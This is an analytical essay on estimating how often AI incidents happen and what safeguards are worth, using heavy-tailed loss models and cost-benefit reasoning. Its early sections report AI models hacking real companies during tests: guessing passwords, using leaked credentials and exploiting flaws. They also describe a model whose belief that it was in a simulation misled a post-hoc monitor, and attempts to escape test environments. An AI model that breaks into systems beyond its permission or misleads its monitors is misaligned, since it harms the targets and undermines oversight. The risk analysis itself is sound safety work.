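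Google and Meta confirmed similar cases. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. It found login details for two of them in public software repositories and guessed a password for the third, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that Google does not consider its behaviour misaligned. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

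Anthropic's four incidents, Google's three and Meta's one are not independent, because all eight took place in tests built by one company, Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular considers the breaches at all four developers a single issue. Accounts of the breach at OpenAI, the fourth developer, conflict. Frenkel, in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, also attributes it to an error by Irregular, but according to Anthropic's July report, OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability.

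If the eight cases were independent, a 95% interval for the expected number in a similar period would run from about 3.5 to 16. If they count as one event, it runs from 0.03 to 5.6. The second interval is more appropriate for estimating how often someone gives a model internet access by mistake. How models behave once they have access is partly a separate question, and the evidence on it is stronger because models from three developers attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

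### From a break-in to a catastrophe

A precursor analysis would next estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. The safeguards on Anthropic's public models were deliberately off during these tests, so Anthropic checked afterwards whether they would have stopped the first three incidents. The filters that block hacking requests would have stopped all three, and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents would have stopped two. Three out of three is encouraging but weak evidence, because, at 95% confidence, it is consistent with a filter that misses up to 63% of such incidents.

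A third safeguard, a monitor that reviews records after the fact, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. The same mistaken argument undermined both the model's own restraint and the monitor, which makes this a real example of a shared cause of failure.

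The later steps have no such data. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, so the incidents contain little information about systems that seek lasting power. They also caused far less than the $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth step. If an analyst gives each of the eight cases a 1 in a million chance of having led to permanent loss of control, the total is 1 in 125,000. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each, it is 1 in 125. Reactor engineers can narrow such a range with data on their remaining safeguards, but for AI the estimate comes almost entirely from judgement.

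Even classifying a precursor event can take time. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, after replaying the transcripts with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In one such test, clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Google's view that Gemini was not misaligned resembles Anthropic's first assessment, which is a reason to treat Google's view as provisional.

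### What to divide by

Calculating a rate of incidents requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. Several denominators can be drawn from Anthropic's figures, and they give very different rates. Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs, including four in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

| What counts as an occasion | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
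| Test runs in the July review, where Anthropic thought internet access was possible | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| All transcripts in the later, wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| Simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 | 82% of runs | 4 in 5 |
| The same exercises, Mythos 5.1 | 33% of runs | 1 in 3 |

The first two rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, mainly because the wider search included training exercises, tests unrelated to hacking and many other records in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Including these records lowers the rate but doesn't reduce the risk. The simulations are biased upwards, because they gave models tasks with no legitimate solution and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions arise in normal use.

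A rate for normal use has two parts:

P(harm) = P(the situation arises) × P(harm | the situation arises).

A good denominator for the second part would be the number of runs in which a model was given an attacking task, could reach real systems and couldn't finish the task legitimately. If Anthropic's records contained 70 such runs, the models did harm in 10% of them, but if they contained 7,000, the rate was 0.1%. The count has to include runs in which a model reached the internet and did nothing wrong.

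Developers should also count hours as well as runs, because the harmful runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and gave the model far more opportunities than a short exchange would. They should count each model separately, because the rate fell from 82% for Mythos 5 to 33% for Mythos 5.1, and a pooled figure would describe neither. The difference between the models also depends on the test. In exercises that required crossing the boundary of a test environment, Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

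The number of known incidents can be wrong too. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January 2026 but came to light only in August. In March, METR had counted weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without major incidents as a reason for confidence. The discovery doesn't refute that evidence, which concerned the released model, because the incident involved an early version under test. But the strength of such evidence depends on how likely people are to notice an incident. If they would notice a fraction d of incidents, n occasions with none on record rule out only rates above about 3/(d × n). The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its July report had not detected the break-ins themselves.

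Anthropic has since installed monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. If it published how many halts each model triggered, and over how many hours of work, outsiders could estimate how often the dangerous situation arises. They would learn less about how often it leads to harm, because a halted run doesn't show what the model would have done next.

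## How far decisions depend on the tail model

Developers and regulators have to choose safeguards long before anyone has good records of how often AI systems do serious harm. They only need to know whether α is above or below a break-even value, and for some choices every plausible value of α leads to the same decision.

### A safeguard that costs $200 million a year

Suppose a serious incident in the AI example has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an average of 0.05 incidents a year, so it pays if the expected loss per incident is above 0.2/0.05 = $4 billion. Under the lognormal the expected loss is $2.7 billion, which makes the safeguard worth only $133 million a year. Under a power law, it breaks even when

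1.59 + 0.05 × 10α/(α − 1) = 4,

which gives an α of about 1.26. If α is lower, the safeguard pays. In terms of the conditional question, it pays if more than about 5.5% of incidents above $10 billion go on to pass $100 billion. With the $100 trillion ceiling, the break-even values barely move, to 1.23 and 5.9%.

A single elicited number can therefore determine the decision. Two experts who agree on the median, the 95th percentile and the frequency of incidents should still give opposite advice if one puts this number at 3% and the other at 8%. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the cost when the ceiling is held fixed.

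| Yearly cost | Expected loss per incident needed | Pays if α is below | Pays if the conditional answer is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $2bn | any value | any value |
| $150m | $3bn | 1.55 | 2.8% |
| $200m | $4bn | 1.23 | 5.9% |
| $400m | $8bn | 0.95 | 11% |
| $1bn | $20bn | 0.75 | 18% |
| $3bn | $60bn | 0.57 | 27% |

Debating tail models is not worthwhile for a safeguard that costs either $100 million or $3 billion. At $100 million, the safeguard is worth buying even if losses cannot exceed $10 billion, because the expected loss would still be $2.1 billion. At $3 billion, it is worth buying only if the tail is heavier than the published estimates for cyber losses, which put α at 0.6 to 0.7.

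The other inputs can matter as much as α. If the yearly chance of an incident is 5% instead of 10%, the $200 million safeguard breaks even only if the expected loss per incident is $8 billion, and the break-even α falls to 0.95. Overprecision in the expert's estimates has the opposite effect, strengthening the case for the safeguard. If the expert's 95th percentile is really a 75th, the safeguard is worth its cost even when losses above that value are no larger on average than under the lognormal.

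### Expected loss, limits and the worst years

A regulator may care more about keeping very large losses rare than about the average loss. It could limit an exceedance probability, for example by requiring that the chance of a loss above $100 billion stay below 1 in 5,000 a year. It could also limit the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which banks and insurers call expected shortfall. The table applies all three rules, with the $100 trillion ceiling. The last two columns describe the risk without the safeguard.

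| Tail | Yearly value of the safeguard | Yearly chance of a loss above $100bn | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $133m | 1 in 20,000 | $15bn |
| α = 2 | $129m | 1 in 20,000 | $14bn |
| α = 1.5 | $154m | 1 in 6,300 | $19bn |
| α = 1.3 | $183m | 1 in 4,000 | $24bn |
| α = 1.1 | $255m | 1 in 2,500 | $39bn |
| α = 0.7 | $1,342m | 1 in 1,000 | $256bn |

The yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion is 0.1 × 0.05 × 10^(−α), which exceeds the limit of 1 in 5,000 when α falls below about 1.40. At an α of 1.3, the risk is over the limit, but the safeguard costs $17 million a year more than it is expected to save. Enforcing the limit can still be reasonable if a $100 billion loss does more harm than a hundred losses of $1 billion. Below an α of about 1.10, the safeguard is worth buying but no longer enough, because halving the chance still leaves it above the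 limit.

A limit of $20 billion on the average loss in the worst 1% of years would bind at almost the same point, an α of 1.44. But an exceedance limit ignores how far a loss goes beyond the threshold, so it can miss the added probability of a loss at the ceiling from permanent loss of control. Suppose α is 2 and 1 incident in 10,000 ends in a total loss of $100 trillion. The yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion rises only from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 17,000, well within the limit, while the value of the safeguard rises by $500 million a year. The average over the worst years would reflect that change, but estimating it involves all the difficulties of estimating the mean. A regulator could instead set exceedance limits at several sizes of loss.

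### The dismal theorem

These calculations give a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar. People who had lost most of what they consume would value an extra dollar far more. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this higher value can make the expected harm from a heavy tail infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

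The theorem first assumes, as economists often do, that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to someone who consumes C, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a person whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much, and the value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The theorem also assumes no known floor on consumption, so a catastrophe could cut it to any fraction of today's level.

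The remaining premise is that people must learn how widely outcomes vary from a finite number of observations. Weitzman assumes that y, the logarithm of the ratio of future consumption to today's, follows a normal curve with an unknown standard deviation. Averaging over the possible standard deviations turns the normal curve into a Student-t distribution. Far from the centre, its density is proportional to |y|^(−m), where m is the number of observations plus a term for prior knowledge.

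The expected value of one more unit of future consumption is then an average of e^(−ηy), weighted by that density. As y falls, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, while the density shrinks only as a power of |y|. That is too slow to offset the growth, so the average is infinite. Read literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

The exponential starts to dominate at about |y| = m/η, and how far out that is matters. If η is 2 and m is 10, consumption at that point is about 1/150 of today's level. If m is 100, it is about 2 × 10^(−22) of today's level, or two millionths of a cent a year for the whole world. With that much evidence, the infinity comes entirely from outcomes that have no physical meaning.

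Weitzman's argument does not depend on the infinity, because he put a floor under consumption. The floor is based on V, the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. If V is 100, people would need 1% more consumption to accept an extra 0.01% risk, which is roughly how individuals value their own lives. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption. In the theorem's final form, the expected value of extra consumption grows without limit as V does, however much data people have. In Weitzman's example, V is 1,000 and society should give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The same formula gives 33% if V is 100. Nobody knows the right V for a whole civilisation, and Weitzman argues that choosing a convenient bound does not remove cost-benefit analysis's dependence on V.

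### Bounds, thin tails and policies

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) replied that it makes little sense to treat the value of an extra dollar as unlimited, and that if that value is capped, a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one. He compared an exponential distribution of warming with a power law, setting both to give a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C by the end of the century. In his model, T degrees of warming reduce consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level.

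If the value of an extra dollar stops rising at 6°C, when consumption is down by 86%, his formulas give an expected value of 11.2 times today's under the exponential and 9.0 times under the power law. If it stops rising at 15°C, the expected value is 13 times today's under the exponential and 17 times under the power law. The exponential gives the higher value with the 6°C limit because it makes moderate warming more likely, with a 36% chance of exceeding 2°C compared with 23% under the power law. The power law's heavier tail matters only if outcomes keep getting worse beyond that limit.

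A survey by Conte and Kelly (2021) shows that other bounds give very different answers. Costello and colleagues found that people should pay 3–5% of consumption to eliminate climate damage, whether the maximum possible warming is 20°C or 50°C, but they assumed that 11°C would cost only 20% of world output. Newbold and Daigneault instead set a minimum level of consumption. With a minimum of 0.5% of today's level, people should pay 10% of consumption, and with a minimum of one ten-millionth, they should pay 99%. Conte and Kelly add that eliminating carbon emissions cost only 7.4% of world output in a standard climate model. A bound that lowers willingness to pay from infinity to 10% therefore leaves the policy unchanged.

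Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argued that a heavy tail isn't enough to produce the dismal result. If the ratio of today's consumption to future consumption follows a power law, the expected value of an extra dollar is infinite only if η exceeds the exponent by at least 1. Nordhaus estimated this exponent at about 4.2 from falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, so η would have to be above 5. Three problems weaken this evidence. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate was only 2.4, so η would have to be only about 3.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports. The most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia. Weitzman's power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, which gives a far heavier tail than the one Nordhaus tested.

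Nordhaus's objection about policy is stronger. The theorem describes how bad the risk is but doesn't include a policy, and a decision depends on how much of the harm a policy prevents. If nobody can deflect the largest asteroids, the tail is irrelevant to spending on asteroid defence. Similarly, suppose the $200 million safeguard halves the number of incidents below $100 billion but stops none of the larger ones. It is then worth between $125 million and $138 million a year for any α from 2 to 0.7, so the tail no longer affects the choice. Anyone who cites a heavy tail as a reason to buy a safeguard should show that the safeguard works against the worst incidents.

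Nordhaus also offers a practical test. An engineer deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings might plan for the 100-year earthquake, then the 1,000-year and 10,000-year ones, and see whether the recommended distance stops changing much. The next table applies this test to the safeguard, again assuming that it works equally well against losses of every size. Each row treats any loss above the amount shown as equal to that amount.

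| Largest loss counted | Value of the safeguard, α = 2 | α = 1.1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $127m | $156m | $187m |
| $1 trillion | $129m | $197m | $353m |
| $10 trillion | $129m | $229m | $683m |
| $100 trillion | $129m | $255m | $1,342m |

When α is 2, the safeguard's estimated value stops changing almost immediately as the analyst includes larger losses. When α is 0.7, the value keeps growing, but including losses above $1 trillion doesn't change the decision because the safeguard is already worth its cost without them. The decision is hardest when α is 1.1, because the safeguard is worth its cost only if the analyst includes losses above $1 trillion. Analysts can run this test on a real decision to find which losses the conclusion depends on, then ask experts about those losses.

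Learning may also weaken the dismal result. Conte and Kelly describe models in which people observe temperatures for a few decades, rule out the most extreme climates and correct their policy in time. *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, by Hwang, Reynès and Tol, finds that the prospect of learning weakens the case for cutting emissions most where the tail had strengthened it most. Weitzman answers that warming continues for centuries after the emissions that cause it, so people may learn too late. How far these models apply to AI depends on the type of incident, because people can learn from losses of control that they reverse but have no chance to correct their policy after a permanent one.

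### What Charles Jones's estimate depends on

The economist Charles Jones applies this kind of analysis to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the $10 million that US agencies typically spend to save one statistical life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

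In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction ten years away. Spending x lowers the risk to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax),

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share that money can remove, and a measures how effective the money is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, money can remove half of it, and a full year's output would eliminate half of that removable part. People care only about their own lives. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

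| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| Removable share of 20% / 80% | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| A year's output eliminates 20% / 80% of the removable risk | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| Life worth $5m / $15m | 8.3% / 20.2% |
| Risk 5 / 20 years away | 16.9% / 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

No single change in the table brings spending below 5%, but larger changes bring it to zero. In 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of money removes, so the model's result depends on two guesses about effectiveness as well as on the probability.

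With the other inputs at their baseline values, Jones's formula gives zero spending when the risk over the decade is below about 0.24%. The 2022 forecasting tournament's estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 fall on both sides of that threshold when spread evenly over the decades. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 0.05% per decade, which justifies no spending, while the AI experts' 3% becomes about 0.4%, which justifies spending around 5% of output. The decision therefore depends on which group's estimate is used. It doesn't depend on α, which isn't in the model because extinction is the only loss the model includes.

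Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes in general, even without considering the interests of distant generations. Pindyck gives a reason for caution about both arguments. If there were twelve possible catastrophes and people would pay 10% of output to avoid each one on its own, they couldn't pay 120% to avoid them all, so the amount for each has to fall. Jones replies that the other existential risks are probably small enough to make little difference.

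### Choosing without knowing α

An analyst who can't settle on one tail model can calculate how much weight the heavier one needs before the decision changes. If α is either 2 or 0.7, the $200 million safeguard is worth its cost once the weight on 0.7 exceeds about 6%. For the earlier panel of ten, in which one expert believed 0.7 and the others 2, the decision depends on how the analyst combines their distributions. Averaging them puts 10% of the weight on 0.7, which justifies the safeguard, but a logarithmic pool gives an expected loss of $2.7 billion, which is too low to justify it.

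Some analysts prefer not to weight the models and instead compare the cost of each possible mistake. Buying the safeguard when α is 2 wastes $71 million a year, while going without it when α is 0.7 gives up a net $1.14 billion. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should therefore buy. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, the same rule favors not buying, since the possible waste is $871 million and the possible missed gain is only $342 million. But if the analyst adds 0.5 as a third possible α, the missed gain rises to about $4 billion and the rule favors buying again. The rule avoids probabilities, but only by letting the most extreme model on the list determine the result. It is useful for showing that one mistake would be much larger than the other, but it is a poor guide when people can't agree on which models are plausible.

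The same figures determine the value of learning the true α. Someone who assigns a 10% probability to α = 0.7 and 90% to α = 2 should buy the safeguard, but will waste $71 million a year if the tail is light. Knowing α for certain would avoid that waste, so it is worth 0.9 × 71, or about $64 million a year. If the safeguard cost $100 million, this knowledge would be worth nothing, because the safeguard would be worth buying under both models.

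Loss records alone won't supply that knowledge soon, because at these rates an incident above $10 billion happens once in 200 years on average. Counts of smaller incidents and answers to repeated conditional questions come sooner but give only rough evidence. The owner of a safeguard with a yearly cost can stop paying if the tail turns out to be light, so there is no reason to wait for better estimates before starting. Waiting would be more attractive if the safeguard required a huge investment up front.

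### Losses the firm doesn't pay for

The developer that would have to install the safeguard bears only part of the loss. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and bankruptcy or a legal cap on damages leaves the rest with victims and taxpayers. If a developer can lose at most $50 billion, the safeguard saves it $125 million a year when α is 2 and $156 million when α is 0.7, so it won't spend $200 million in either case. The safeguard is worth $1.34 billion a year to society when α is 0.7. The developer may therefore have no financial reason to use even a perfectly accurate tail model.

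With α at 1.1, a developer would need to be liable for losses up to about $1.2 trillion before the safeguard paid for itself. Raising a legal cap on liability doesn't help much if the company has far less than that. Compulsory insurance moves the problem to insurers, which can also go bankrupt. Conte and Kelly review research on natural disasters, which shows that insurers have to charge more to hold reserves against extreme losses, sometimes more than customers will pay for full cover.

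Jones writes that the actions of AI laboratories involve "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Carpenter and colleagues observe that if the public ends up covering AI losses, governments will need their own estimates of how large those losses could be. A government could also require the safeguard, and the decision would then depend on the regulator's estimate of α rather than the company's. Companies have other motives for caution, including reputation and their founders' own views, but none of these grows in proportion to losses beyond what the company can pay.

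### Whether to ignore very small probabilities

Some people would avoid many of these difficulties by treating probabilities below some level as zero. Nordhaus's example of an asteroid that would end all consumption shows the appeal. Suppose deflecting it costs $10 trillion. If the loss counts as infinitely bad, society should pay even when the chance of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). No society behaves like that, and one that did would spend everything on the first such threat anyone described. Very small estimates are also mostly guesswork, so a policy based on them depends on what the person guessing happens to imagine.

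Weitzman objects that being small and imprecise is no reason to set a probability to exactly zero, and that any cut-off is arbitrary. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off can depend on the time period chosen. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. Analysts who ignore anything below 1 in 10,000 would dismiss the yearly risk but count the risk over the rest of the century. They can also exclude a danger by dividing it into enough separate scenarios that each falls below the cut-off.

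A cut-off can reverse an ordinary decision too. With α at 1.1, the yearly chance of a loss above about $350 billion is below 1 in 10,000. If the analyst counts any such loss as only $350 billion, the safeguard's value drops from $255 million to $179 million a year, which is less than it costs.

"Unlikely" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities up to 5%. By that standard, most things people insure against are extremely unlikely, including car crashes and death in a given year. Quiggin estimates that half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes in that range. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a 1% risk, but it doesn't extend to risks as improbable as Nordhaus's asteroid.

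If the worst outcome has a finite value, the asteroid case can be handled without a cut-off. If V is 1,000 and the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion, society should pay about one ten-millionth of its consumption, or roughly $10 million for a world that consumes $100 trillion a year. It would pay for a cheap telescope but would not spend $10 trillion. Someone who thinks V has no limit, for instance because extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives, must still either adopt a cut-off or let remote possibilities determine every decision, and both options have serious drawbacks.

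Most of the AI estimates are much larger than that. Any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities that still justified buying fire insurance would also keep Carlsmith's 5% and the tournament's 0.38% and 3%, as long as people applied it to the whole period. Whether to use a cut-off matters more for figures that come from extending a curve, such as the 1 in 2 billion chance that an incident reaches the $100 trillion ceiling when α is 2. A number like that is more likely to be a sign that the model has left something out than to be the true risk, so it is better to check the model than to ignore the number or multiply it by an enormous loss.
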